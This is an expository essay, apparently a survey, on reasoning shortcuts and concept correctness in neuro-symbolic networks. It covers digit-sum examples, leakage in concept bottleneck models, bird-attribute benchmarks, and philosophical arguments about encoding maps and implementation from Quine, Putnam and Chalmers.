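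Alternative assignments often come from symmetries in the constraints. With the two original sums, 0 and 3 share a constraint and so do 1 and 2, but no constraint connects the two pairs. Swapping 1 and 2 therefore has no effect on the sum of 0 and 3. A simple test is to exchange two concept names in a valid assignment and check whether the result is also valid. If it is, the task has a shortcut.

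Passing this test doesn't guarantee a unique answer. The paper gives an example with three outputs, where the second must be one more than the first and the third one more than the second, with 2 wrapping around to 0. Exchanging any two names breaks a constraint, but (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) both fit as well as the intended assignment, (0, 1, 2). The constraints connect all three outputs, so connectedness doesn't guarantee a unique answer either. Outside special cases, no known general property does, so the algorithm has to search.

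Deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete. A shortcut is easy to check once found, but every known method for proving that none exists takes exponential time in the worst case. Counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, which is thought to be harder still, and finding the smallest set of additional constraints that removes them is NP-hard.

In the paper's experiments on eight rsbench tasks, the solver needed about half a second at most. On the two driving tasks, which have 21 outputs each, it stopped after finding 10,000 alternatives, so we can infer little from that time about how long proving uniqueness would take at that size. The only tasks it certified as free of shortcuts had four and five outputs. The driving counts also come from a handful of synthetic cases, and a full training set might exclude many of the alternatives.

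Both certificates assume that the remapping is one-to-one. Without that assumption, one of the two tasks has four shortcuts and the other has two. The task with two is MNIST-Half, which uses digits 0 to 4 and the sums 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. An extractor can merge 2 and 4 by reading both as 3, read 3 as 2, and still get every sum right, because 3 + 2 = 5 and 3 + 3 = 6. A unique solution rules out merged concepts only if the search included them, although the paper argues that uniqueness rules them out anyway and so the restriction loses nothing. Trained networks do merge concepts, as DeepProbLog did on MNIST-EvenOdd. The algorithm can run without the restriction, and a developer who wants a guarantee should run it that way unless something else prevents merging.

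The counting program in rsbench instead builds a logical formula whose solutions are the remappings, then estimates how many there are. It relies on separate processing, because without it the formula would be far too large for current solvers.

### Which remappings each remedy removes

If a task has shortcuts, developers can change the data, the rules, the training objective or the extractor. The 16 remappings that fit the two original sums show what each change does.

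A concept label rules out every remapping that contradicts it. Labelling a picture of a 1 leaves four of the 16 remappings, or two of the eight one-to-one ones. (*Constraint-Based Analysis* gives four for the one-to-one case in its introduction, but its appendix lists the correct two.) Labelling a 0 as well leaves only the intended remapping. With $r$ concept names, identifying the right one of $k+1$ candidates takes at least $\log_r(k+1)$ labels, rounded up. For eight candidates and four names, that is two. Labelling every output on which the candidates differ is always enough. These numbers assume that one label fixes a concept's meaning wherever the concept occurs. An extractor that processes all concepts together could fit the labelled combinations and get the others wrong, so in the worst case it needs labels for every combination.

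Training on several tasks that share concepts removes every remapping that fails at least one task. If the system must also predict the products 0 × 3 = 0 and 1 × 2 = 2, four remappings remain. None of them merges digits, but they can still swap 0 with 3 and 1 with 2, because neither a sum nor a product depends on the order of the digits. Requiring the system to predict which digit is larger would remove the swaps. Swapping 4 and 5 also leaves their sum at 9 and their product at 20, so the overview is wrong to claim that the sums and products of the pairs 4, 5 and 3, 2 determine all four digits. Combining sums and products did work in the 2023 experiment by Marconato and colleagues, presumably because the three training pairs had digits in common. With products alone, the concept score was 37.6 for DeepProbLog and 78.1 for Logic Tensor Networks; with both tasks, both scores exceeded 98.

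A reconstruction penalty requires a second network to redraw the input from the predicted concepts and some information about style. If the extractor labels both 1 and 2 as 1, the second network doesn't have the information to draw the right digit. The penalty therefore removes the eight remappings that merge digits and leaves the eight one-to-one remappings, including every swap. The penalty is also hard to apply to street scenes, where the second network would have to redraw a pedestrian against a complex background.

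The digit example has so far assumed that the extractor processes each picture separately, which limits what it can learn. An extractor that sees both pictures together can remap each pair as a whole. It can report the pairs (0, 3) and (1, 2) as any of the four pairs that sum to 3, and (1, 1) as any of the three that sum to 2. Even with all four sums in the training data, 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 ways of reporting the training pairs remain. This is why separate processing made such a difference in the parity and addition experiments. Separate processing would not have worked for the parity of two bits, because an extractor that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 still gets the parity right. With three bits, the same mistake changes the parity. To process objects separately in driving scenes, developers first have to find them, and the detectors they use for this also make mistakes.

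The 2023 study compared several other remedies on MNIST-EvenOdd, where separate processing alone had not been enough. The table gives concept F1 scores from 0 to 100. The entropy penalty encourages an extractor to use all concept values about equally often.

| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
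| Entropy penalty | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Concept labels | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Reconstruction and labels | 1.9 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
| Entropy penalty and labels | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

Reconstruction alone didn't help, as we would expect in a task where the extractor can exchange even and odd digits. More surprisingly, DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks seem not to have learned the concept labels when given those alone, since a system that had learned even one labelled digit would probably have had an average score of several points. Marconato and colleagues chose the training settings for performance on the task labels, which may have favoured settings in which the concept labels had little influence. A remedy that reduces the number of shortcuts in theory can still fail in training.

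On the driving dataset BDD-OIA, the entropy penalty raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 39.4 to 48.1 without hurting its action score. Concept labels alone gave 60.5, and adding the penalty gave 61.7.

Ensembles are meant to show which concepts the labels do not determine, though they do not remove any remappings. A method called bears trains several extractors to predict the labels well while encouraging them to differ in their concepts, and then averages their outputs. Suppose the training data contain the first three sums, and one extractor has learned the intended remapping while another has swapped 1 and 2. Their average gives full probability to a single digit for images of 0 and 3, but splits it evenly between 1 and 2 for images of either, so a developer knows which digits to label. According to the overview, five to ten extractors are enough in practice, and using their disagreement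 to choose which concepts to label worked better than using the uncertainty of a single ordinary system.

The average must preserve which concepts occur together. For a picture of a 1 next to a picture of a 2, splitting the probability evenly between "1, 2" and "2, 1" always gives the correct sum of 3. Averaging each picture separately would also give "1, 1" and "2, 2" a probability of 0.25 each, and the probability of the correct sum would fall to 0.5. If extractors that all predict the labels perfectly disagree about a concept, the labels do not determine it. Agreement is weaker evidence that the labels do determine it, because the extractors may all have learned the same shortcut.

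### What happens when the assumptions fail

The most common problem is that the training data leave out some cases. This allows more remappings to fit, as in MNIST-EvenOdd. Even when only one mapping fits, it is settled only for the cases covered in training. The four sums determine how the extractor classifies the digits 0 to 3, but they don't constrain its output for a 4. If the extractor processes both pictures together, it can also misclassify familiar digits when they appear in a new pair.

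The assumption that the input determines the concepts can fail. If a van hides part of the pavement, for example, the image doesn't show whether anybody is standing behind it. The correct output is then a probability, which the counting formula doesn't cover because it compares definite combinations. A similar problem arises when the concepts don't determine the label. The 2023 study shows that the best-scoring extractors may then include, or even consist entirely of, uncertain ones that are not mixtures of the counted remappings. If the label also depends on something in the image that no concept describes, training can encode the missing information in the concept scores, a problem known as leakage.

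Errors in the rules or labels can do more damage, because they can force the wrong concepts. Suppose the training data record the sum of two 1s as 4 instead of 2, and the other three sums are correct. Then α(1) has to be 2 and α(2) has to be 1, so the only remapping that fits the data perfectly swaps 1 and 2. The check at the start of the constraint-based algorithm would catch this, since the intended remapping gives 1 + 1 = 2, but only if the developer takes the constraints from the recorded labels instead of assuming that the labels follow the rule.

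If the system learns the rules as well as the concepts, labels on the final answers cannot determine what the concepts are called. A system that reports every 1 as "2" and every 2 as "1" can learn an addition table with those two entries exchanged and get every sum right. Perfect performance can then show at most that the system distinguishes the right categories. A developer needs at least a few examples labelled with their concepts to match names to categories.

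## Is agreement with human concept labels enough?

Suppose people label every concept in a test set, and the extractor's output matches every label. This match rules out many mistakes that accuracy on the final answers cannot. The driving extractor that reports pedestrians as red lights would mislabel the first pedestrian who appeared without a red light, and a digit reader that swaps 1 and 2 would mislabel both digits.

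### Symbol correctness

Bembenek and Murray (2024), in *Symbol Correctness in Deep Neural Networks Containing Symbolic Layers*, define the property that such a check looks for. They describe a system as three functions applied in turn. A network $f_\theta$ turns an input $x$ into numbers, a grounding function $g$ turns the numbers into symbols, and a symbolic program $p$ computes the answer from the symbols. Let $f^*(x)$ stand for the true symbols and $o(x)$ for the correct answer. The system is output correct on $x$ if

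$$p(g(f_\theta(x))) = o(x),$$

and symbol correct on $x$ if

$$g(f_\theta(x)) = f^*(x).$$

Suppose a system that adds two handwritten digits is given images of a 3 and a 5. If it classifies them as 3 and 5 and answers 8, it is both symbol correct and output correct. If it classifies both as 4, it still answers 8, but it is only output correct. When the program that adds the digits is right, symbol correctness guarantees output correctness, but the reverse doesn't hold, as reasoning shortcuts show.

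Bembenek and Murray argue that symbol correctness is worth having even if it doesn't improve the answers. A system that reads a handwritten 3 and 5 as 4 and 4 still gets the right sum, 8. If an engineer replaces addition with subtraction, that system gives 0, while a symbol-correct system gives −2 without more training. Symbol correctness also matters for proofs. We can prove that the sum is at least as large as each digit the program receives, but, like the earlier proof about stopping for pedestrians, this proof applies to the handwritten digits only if the symbols are correct.

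They trained 100 differently initialised networks with each of three training methods. With the method that resembles DeepProbLog's, 94 networks reached 98% on both sums and symbols, and the other six averaged 48% on sums and 0% on symbols. These six typically misread digits by one, sometimes too high and sometimes too low, so the errors cancelled about half the time. A developer would have rejected them for their sums alone, so the experiment is weaker evidence of hidden failure than the runs with near-perfect answers described earlier.

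Both definitions apply to one input at a time, so perfect agreement on a test set establishes symbol correctness on that set. If 1,000 randomly drawn images produce no errors, we can also be 95% confident that the error rate on images from the same source is below about 0.3%. The definition does not specify how the network arrives at a symbol, what else its scores contain before $g$ turns them into symbols, or what happens on unfamiliar inputs.

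### Concepts predicted from their companions

Most of the evidence on these points comes from concept bottleneck networks, which use a learned label predictor instead of fixed rules to compute the final label from the concept scores. Developers usually train the concept predictor on human concept labels, so we should expect high agreement with those labels. The standard dataset is CUB, which contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Researchers commonly use 112 of its labelled attributes, such as wing colour and beak length.

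In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) tested whether a network's prediction for a body part depends on that part. They blacked out either the region containing that part or an unrelated part, and measured how far the concept's score moved on a scale from 0 to 1. On CUB, hiding the relevant part moved the score by 0.113 on average, and hiding an unrelated part by 0.107. In one photograph, the network predicted the colour of a tail that the mask had covered. On COCO, a collection of everyday scenes whose concepts are objects such as bowls and spoons, the averages were 0.144 and 0.095.

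Even a good extractor would have a fairly low average on CUB, because most attributes are absent from any one bird and hiding a part that isn't red shouldn't change the score for "red". But hiding the relevant part should still change the score much more than hiding another part. Raman and colleagues conclude that the network infers the tail's colour from the head or body. This inference works on ordinary photographs because a bird's species largely determines the colours of all these parts.

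They also prove a bound on the error of such guessing. Suppose each of $s$ other attributes, when it takes a certain value, predicts the tail colour with an error of at most $a$, and takes that value in at least a share $b$ of the images. Then, by their theorem, some predictor can ignore the tail and have an error of at most $a + (1-b)^s$. With $a = 0.02$, $b = 0.5$ and six such attributes, that is below 4%. The theorem as stated omits a necessary assumption, that the attributes take these values roughly independently, since six that always do so together predict no better than one. But the conclusion holds for many real datasets, in which many distinct attributes occur alongside a concept.

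Correlation is sometimes less damaging than this. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) found that simple classifiers reading concepts from a network's hidden activations performed about equally well until the correlation between two concepts in the training data exceeded 0.5. However, *Probing the Probes* (2025) found that classifiers of the same kind often reached high accuracy while relying heavily on features that merely accompany the concept.

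### Scores that carry more than the concept

Leakage can occur even in a concept bottleneck network that gets every concept right, because the concept scores can also pass on other information. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy. One concept is tumour grade, meaning how aggressive the tumour looks under the microscope. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the concepts.

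Suppose, for example, that the network gives a low-grade tumour a score of 0.1 if the cancer hasn't spread and 0.4 if it has, and gives a high-grade tumour 0.6 or 0.9 in the same two cases. If scores above 0.5 count as "high grade", the network grades every patient's tumour correctly. But the label predictor receives the exact score, which also indicates whether the cancer has spread. If a clinician replaces the score with the true grade, entered as 0 or 1, the label predictor loses that information.

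Parisini and colleagues measure this with the concepts-task leakage score,

$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\; \frac{I(\hat{c}_i, y) - I(c_i, y)}{H(y)}\right),$$

where $\hat{c}_i$ is the predicted score for concept $i$, $c_i$ its true value and $y$ the label. $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the label, and $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If the four kinds of patient are equally common and treatment depends only on spread, the true grade carries no information about treatment and the score settles it completely, so the leakage is 1, the maximum. A second measure, interconcept leakage, compares how much two predicted concepts reveal about each other with how much their true values do.

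Parisini and colleagues trained pairs of networks that were almost equally accurate to show that ordinary scores don't reveal the problem. They then replaced all the predicted concepts with the true ones. The last column gives the resulting loss in label accuracy, relative to a label predictor trained on true concepts from the start. All three datasets are synthetic.

| Dataset | How the two networks differ | Concept accuracy | Label accuracy | Loss with true concepts |
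|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy | Concepts as probabilities / as unbounded scores | 0.993 / 0.995 | 0.990 / 0.991 | 0.000 / 0.301 |
| dSprites | Weight on concept labels in training: 5 / 0.5 | 0.993 / 0.992 | 0.965 / 0.965 | 0.000 / 0.139 |
| 3dshapes | Weight on concept labels in training: 0.1 / 0.01 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.000 / 0.674 |

Both 3dshapes networks got every concept and every label right, but one of them lost 67 points of accuracy when its label predictor was given the correct concepts. The predictor had learned to rely on something other than whether each concept was present. Both networks used probabilities, so the loss can't be due to the number that the experimenters chose to stand for "true", as part of it could be with unbounded scores.

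The correlation between concepts-task leakage and this loss ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 across eight datasets and variants, including real photographs of birds and skin lesions. The leakage score is therefore informative but far from a substitute for trying the replacement. It also has to be estimated from samples, and Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* that the stability of a similar measure depended on the classifier they used to estimate it.

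A low leakage score doesn't show that a network uses its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four types of network and found a concepts-task leakage of 0.052 in the ordinary concept bottleneck network and only 0.002 in one called ECBM. ECBM leaked so little because it predicts the label from the image and bypasses the concepts, so they didn't need to carry extra information. The figures come from a single training run per network, but the explanation follows from ECBM's design.

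One remedy is to round each score to 0 or 1 before the label predictor receives it. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls this approach ad hoc. In the cancer example, rounding removes the difference between 0.6 and 0.9, but the network then cannot take the spread of the cancer into account.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that banning leakage often sacrifices too much accuracy. Real concept lists are usually incomplete. A network that must recognise reptiles without a concept for scales will do badly unless its concept scores carry some extra information. Banning leakage also doesn't make the network's decisions fully explicable, because the listed concepts don't determine the answer. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore proposes training networks to predict well when all their concepts are replaced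 by true values, so that corrections still work and the extra information does no harm.

That defence is reasonable if the aim is an accurate system that people can correct. It helps much less if the aim is to show that the network computes its answer from the named concepts, because a network with harmless leakage still bases part of its answer on unnamed information.

### Familiar concepts in new combinations

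If a network infers a bird's crown colour from its species, it should get the colour wrong when a bird's crown is unusual for its species. Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) generated images of such birds for *SUB*, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. An image generator produced 500 pictures for each pairing of a species with a new attribute. A second network discarded pictures that didn't show the attribute, and people checked samples of the rest. The final set has 38,400 images, 50 for each of 768 pairings.

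The researchers tested networks trained on CUB. The table shows how often each network reported the new attribute and how often it still reported the old one. The last column shows how often each network agreed with the concept labels on ordinary CUB test images. All figures are percentages.

| | Reported the new attribute | Still reported the old one | Agreement on CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck, parts trained separately | 40.8 | 48.4 | 96.7 |
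| Concept bottleneck, parts trained together | 34.3 | 46.0 | 96.9 |
| Concept embedding network | 45.7 | 12.8 | 81.3 |
| A separate network for each concept | 0.4 | 0.0 | 79.4 |
| People | 94.0 | 3.2 | 82.5 |

The network in the first row predicted the old attribute more often than the new one. Leakage can't explain this, because the network's concept predictor received no training signal from the label predictor. The separate networks in the fourth row hardly ever predicted either attribute but still matched almost 80% of the CUB labels, presumably because most attributes are absent from most birds. A network can therefore have high average agreement with the labels even if it never detects a particular concept.

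Some of the drop may come from the images being synthetic, although the people who labelled them had little trouble. The network often predicted the old attribute, which is better evidence that the combination itself caused the drop. We would expect this error from a network that recognises the species and fills in its usual features.

The CUB labels made this error easy to learn. Concept labels for a species usually come from a majority vote over all its pictures, so every picture of that species gets the same labels. "Has a yellow crown" and "belongs to a species that usually has a yellow crown" are therefore labelled identically in training. When Bader and colleagues trained the first network on labels for individual pictures instead, it predicted the old attribute in only 26.4% of the images, but it also predicted the new one less often, in 32.8%. Large pretrained networks were somewhat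 better at ignoring the old attribute than the first two networks in the table. Given a choice among the values of an attribute, the best of them picked the new value 46.8% of the time, compared with 92.4% for people and 9.3% for random guessing.

### Meanings that coincide on every observed case

In all these examples, the labels fit more than one meaning. If every pedestrian in a driving dataset is upright and moving, and nothing else is, an extractor that agrees with every "pedestrian" label may equally well be detecting upright moving shapes.

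Philosophers have discussed the same difficulty for words and thoughts. In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit appears. "Rabbit" fits everything the linguist observes, but so does "undetached part of a rabbit". Saul Kripke, in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), considered somebody who has only added numbers below 57. That person's past answers fit addition, but they also fit an operation that gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise.

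Jerry Fodor's "disjunction problem" is closer to the case of a detector. Suppose a symbol means whatever switches it on. If horses switch it on, and so do cows on dark nights, then it means "horse or cow on a dark night" and is never wrong. One response, which Ruth Millikan and others developed, is to look at what the symbol is for. On this view, a frog snaps at small dark moving things, but its visual signal means something like "food", because the signal helped the frog's ancestors survive by catching food. Fodor objected that the small dark moving things around those ancestors mostly were food, so the frog's evolutionary history fits both descriptions equally well. The same objection applies to training, which rewards a detector of upright moving shapes as much as a detector of pedestrians if the two agree on the training data.

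Engineers have an advantage over biologists here, because they can simply say what a symbol is supposed to mean. If the "pedestrian" symbol switches on for a flapping banner, that is an error, whatever the network's training rewarded. What remains to be found out is which property the network actually detects, and new test cases can help with that. Suppose the extractor receives short video clips:

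| Clip | "Pedestrian" | "Upright moving shape" | "Human outline" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person walking | on | on | on |
| Empty road | off | off | off |
| Person standing still | on | off | on |
| Cardboard figure outside a shop | off | off | on |

The first two clips fit all three meanings. The standing person rules out "upright moving shape" and the cardboard figure rules out "human outline", so of the three, only "pedestrian" fits an extractor that gets all four clips right. But "person" fits it too, and an extractor for "person" would also switch on for passengers at a bus window. A clip of such a bus would separate "pedestrian" from "person", but not from "pedestrian in daylight".

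No finite test ends this process. If a camera can produce $N$ different images, there are $2^N$ ways to divide them into those with the concept and those without. Labeling $n$ of the images leaves $2^{N-n}$ divisions that fit the labels. Nearly all of these are bizarre, and David Lewis suggested that some candidates are better suited to be meanings because they pick out more natural categories. A developer who stops after testing the plausible rivals relies on a similar idea, that networks tend to learn categories people would find natural.

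Experiments give limited support to that assumption. Raman and colleagues trained networks on pictures of triangles and squares in fixed positions, where the shape in one position gave no information about the others. The networks reached perfect concept accuracy. But when the researchers searched for the most damaging changes to pixels outside a shape's position, they could move that shape's score by at least 0.4 on average, and by more than 0.9 in networks with seven layers. Such images are unlikely to occur in practice, and blacking out another shape moved the score in a seven-layer network by only 0.05, compared with 0.5 for blacking out the shape itself. These networks detected roughly what they were meant to detect on inputs close to the training data, but their categories did not match concepts like "triangle" on inputs further away.

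Agreement with labels also cannot separate concepts that apply to the same images. In Quine's example, a rabbit and its parts always appear together, so no picture can separate "rabbit" from "part of a rabbit". The same is true of "pedestrian" and "part of a pedestrian". A rule that counts pedestrians can tell them apart, since one person has many parts. Quine thought a translator could keep the "part" reading by also reinterpreting the speaker's words for counting, but there is less room for that when engineers have fixed the counting rule themselves.

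### Designing a concept-level test

A good test uses labels from people who look at each input, independently of the source of the training labels. In the last column of the bird table, the first network agreed with 96.7% of CUB's species-level labels, while annotators who looked at individual pictures agreed with only 82.5%. Annotators make mistakes, but a network that matches the labels so much better than they do is probably reproducing facts about the species, including some not visible in the picture.

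The same caution applies to labels generated by another network. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) studied concept bottleneck networks that learn from the labels of pretrained vision-language networks. They found that these labels can differ considerably from those of experts. A test that took its labels from the same vision-language network would count that network's mistakes as correct answers. They also found that concept accuracy didn't correlate strongly with other aspects of concept quality, such as freedom from leakage, so a test should measure those separately. One simple check is to give the label predictor the true concepts and see whether its accuracy falls.

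The test inputs should distinguish the intended meaning from the most likely alternatives, which a developer can find by listing whatever regularly accompanies the concept in the training data. For each item on the list, the test needs examples of the concept without that item and of the item without the concept. If "pedestrian" regularly appears with movement, for example, the test needs people standing still and moving objects that aren't people. The test should also include known concepts in combinations that were left out of training, with separate scores for detecting concepts that are present and for not reporting those that are absent. The same list is useful before training. When Raman and colleagues trained networks on more of the available combinations, the scores for a concept depended less on which other concepts were present.

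Finally, the test should use the concepts under a different rule, as Bortolotti and colleagues did when they allowed cars to cross red lights in an emergency. The new rule has to give different answers for the meanings the developer wants to separate. For example, asking whether the sum is even would not expose a system that reads 3 and 5 as 4 and 4, but asking which digit is larger or what their product is would.

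## What does a proof of correspondence show if the mapping can be chosen freely?

No finite set of labelled images can rule out every rival meaning of a concept. A mathematical proof can cover every state of a network, and researchers have such proofs for some networks built to follow a logical theory. Each proof depends on the choice of encoding map, the function that assigns interpretations to the network's states. If any map is allowed, a proof exists for every network and every consistent theory.

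### Networks that run a logic program

A logic program $P$ consists of rules such as "C if A" and of facts, which are rules without conditions. Its operator $T_P$ turns one interpretation $M$ into another by applying every rule once:

$$T_P(M)(H) = \text{true} \iff P \text{ has a rule "} H \text{ if } B_1, \dots, B_n \text{" with } B_1, \dots, B_n \text{ all true in } M.$$

$T_P$ makes an atom false if no rule makes it true. d'Avila Garcez and Odense define the program's models as the fixed points of $T_P$, the interpretations it leaves unchanged. The earlier hand-wired example has the fact A and the rules "C if A" and "C if B". If only A is true at the start, applying $T_P$ once makes C true, and applying it again changes nothing. The resulting interpretation, with A and C true and B false, is the program's only fixed point.

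The network for this program has neurons A, B and C and a hidden neuron h. Odense and d'Avila Garcez trace it from the state in which only B and C are on:

| | A | B | h | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| After one update | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| After two updates | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After three updates | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

C turns off at the first update because h was off at the start, then turns on again at the second. The network has then reached its stable state, which stands for the program's only model.

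Activation takes one update to pass from A and B to h and another to pass from h to C, so two updates correspond to one application of $T_P$. After two updates, A is on, B is off, and C is on if and only if A or B was on at the start. $T_P$ gives the same result for all eight combinations of A, B and C. The network therefore matches the program step by step, as well as ending in the program's model.

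A soundness proof shows that the same recipe works for every program of a certain kind. KBANN, a system from 1994, translates programs without negation or cycles into feed-forward networks. CILP, from 1999, also handles cycles by connecting each atom's output neuron back to its input neuron, provided the program has a fixed point where the network can settle. The rule "A if not A" has none, because applying $T_P$ repeatedly switches A on and off forever. For programs in its class, the proof covers every starting state, which no test set could do. But it relates the network only to the program, so it would hold even if the program's rules were false.

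### What training does to the proof

CILP replaces the step function with a smooth one so that training can adjust the weights, but the proof holds only for the weights that the recipe prescribes. Small changes to the example show what can go wrong, even with the step function kept.

Suppose training lowers the weight from h to C from 1 to 0.9. C then receives 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 and stays off, so the network settles in a state where A is true and C is false, which violates "C if A". With a starting weight of 2, the weight could fall further before this happened, but ordinary training on data doesn't stop it from falling below 1.

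Suppose training raises C's bias from −1 to 0 instead. C is then on regardless of h's value. The stable state is the same, and the network still meets the definition of a semantic encoding of the program. But it no longer follows the program's steps, because C stays on even if we hold A and B off. A proof that the stable states match the models would still hold, but a proof that the network computes $T_P$ would fail, because it must also cover states that the network only passes through or never reaches by itself.

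### Networks equivalent to a logic

Some results hold for all possible weights, so training cannot invalidate them. Gadi Pinkas published one of the oldest in 1995. It concerns Hopfield networks, which are recurrent networks where each connection has the same weight in both directions. An energy function assigns a number to each state of the network. Updating one neuron at a time never raises the energy, and the network settles in a local minimum, where no change to a single neuron would lower it.

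Pinkas matched these networks with penalty logic, which attaches a weight to each sentence. An interpretation incurs that weight as a penalty if it violates the sentence, and the models are the interpretations with the lowest total. For example, take the sentences "A" with weight 2, "not B" with weight 1 and "if A then B" with weight 3. Writing $a$ and $b$ for the truth values, 1 or 0, the total penalty is

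$$2(1-a) + b + 3a(1-b) = 2 + a + b - 3ab.$$

This is also the energy of a Hopfield network with two neurons, each with a bias of −1, joined by a connection of weight 3. The penalty is 1 if both atoms are true, 2 if both are false and 3 if only one is true, so the only model is the assignment that makes both true.

The equivalence does not guarantee that the network will settle in a model. If both neurons are off, each receives −1 and stays off, even though that state is not a model. The energy function also determines only how interpretations are ranked, not which sentences the knowledge base contains. "Not A" with weight 1, "not B" with weight 1 and "A and B" with weight 3 give a total of $3 + a + b - 3ab$, which is 1 more than the earlier total for every interpretation. The same network therefore corresponds to a knowledge base that contains "A" and to one that contains "not A".

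Every Hopfield network has an equivalent knowledge base of this kind, even if its weights are random, so the equivalence is no evidence that training has produced the intended knowledge base. d'Avila Garcez and Odense add that proving a correspondence exists doesn't necessarily show how to translate. They also list equivalences for graph neural networks, which take graphs as input, and for transformers, the networks behind most language models, but the theorems they cite for these each prove only one direction. Barceló and colleagues (2020) constructed a graph network for every formula of a certain logic, and Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) found a formula for every transformer of limited numerical precision.

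### Encoding any theory in any network

All these proofs use an intuitive encoding map, in which an atom is true when its neuron is on. But the definition of semantic encoding allows any map, and d'Avila Garcez and Odense show that a network with a single stable state can therefore be a semantic encoding of any knowledge base $L$. The map assigns the models of $L$ to the stable state and anything at all to the other states, so the network represents exactly the models of $L$.

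The hand-wired network has a single stable state, and the driving rule about pedestrians and red lights has four models. The network encodes the rule if we assign those four models to the stable state, but it encodes the opposite rule if we assign that rule's models instead. In *A Semantic Framework for Neuro-symbolic Computation*, an earlier version of their journal paper, Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2022) write that with unrestricted maps, whether an encoding exists depends only on the number of models and the number of recurring states. For propositional logic, even the number of states makes no difference, because we can assign the same four models to every state, and the union and intersection of these identical sets are still those four models.

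Nothing is wrong with the proof. All the information about traffic is in the map, and any other network would have served as well.

### A rock, a wall and an ambiguous unit

Philosophers encountered this problem while discussing whether the mind is a computer. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, a machine that moves among a limited number of states by fixed rules. *A Behavioural Foundation for Natural Computing and a Programmability Test* (2013) points out that Putnam's theorem covers automata without input or output.

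The two-neuron network that alternates between "both off" and "both on" is such an automaton. A rock warming in the sun is in a slightly different physical state each minute. If we call its states in minutes 1 and 3 "both off" and its states in minutes 2 and 4 "both on", the rock goes through the same sequence as the network over those four minutes, and under the network's encoding map it encodes "A if and only if B". Putnam added that specifying inputs and outputs doesn't remove the freedom to choose the mapping, because we could still group the internal states of an object with the right outward behaviour to fit any automaton with that behaviour.

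John Searle said in 1992 that the wall behind him was implementing WordStar, a word processor of the time, because the wall has so many molecules that some pattern in their movements has the same structure as the program. If everything implements every program, he argued, then calling the brain a computer explains nothing about thinking.

A third case uses ordinary groupings. d'Avila Garcez and Odense cite a network by Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir (2022) that computes either AND or OR, depending on how one groups its states. A unit with three activation levels can reproduce the effect. Its output is low if both inputs are low, high if both are high, and medium otherwise.

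| Inputs | Output | If only "high" counts as 1 | If "medium" and "high" count as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| low, medium | medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | medium | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| medium, medium | medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| medium, high | medium | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |

The third column is the truth table of AND and the fourth is that of OR. Both groupings are simple, and both are correct for every input.

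### Counterfactuals and parts

David Chalmers replied to Putnam that an implementation must also get the counterfactuals right. The two-neuron network would move to "both on" if we started it with only A on. The rock has no state that stands for "only A on". If a cloud had covered the sun in minute 2, the rock would have entered a state that the map doesn't include.

Chalmers showed in 1996 that this demand is too weak by itself for automata without inputs. Any object with a dial and a clock can meet it, because each dial setting can stand for a different starting state and the clock can track the progress of the run. He therefore required states to have parts, and called this kind of automaton a combinatorial state automaton. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) explains that each component of its computational state must have its own counterpart in the physical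 system.

The arbitrary encoding of the traffic rule fails this requirement. To test the encoding, we would have to switch "pedestrian" from false to true and see whether "stop" follows, but no part of the network stands for "pedestrian". The hand-wired network meets the requirement for the rules about C, but fails it once training has raised C's bias to 0. The requirement therefore distinguishes two networks that are both semantic encodings of the same program under the same map. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* raises the question of whether stronger triviality arguments can get around such requirements.

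*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) answers Putnam by requiring a system to produce independent outputs in response to distinct inputs, which a wall doesn't do however its states are renamed afterwards. The requirement also excludes rocks and the hand-wired network, which takes no input. It doesn't decide between the two groupings of the three-level unit, which responds to its inputs and passes Chalmers's test under both.

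Mechanistic accounts, such as Marcin Miłkowski's (2013), require the system's components to be related to one another in a way that preserves the relations between the components of the computation. This again excludes maps that treat the whole state as one item without dividing it into parts. But AND and OR need the same components here, two inputs and an output, so the unit's mechanism is compatible with both. Exchanging the names "pedestrian" and "red light" also preserves every relation in the driving rule, so a mechanism doesn't determine which name belongs to which input.

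### What the states are about

Oron Shagrir's semantic account (2020) can resolve these cases because it distinguishes computations partly by the information that physical states carry about the outside world. Suppose the unit's inputs come from two cameras. The unit computes OR if a medium level indicates a pedestrian, since medium is then grouped with "high", and AND if a medium level is only background noise.

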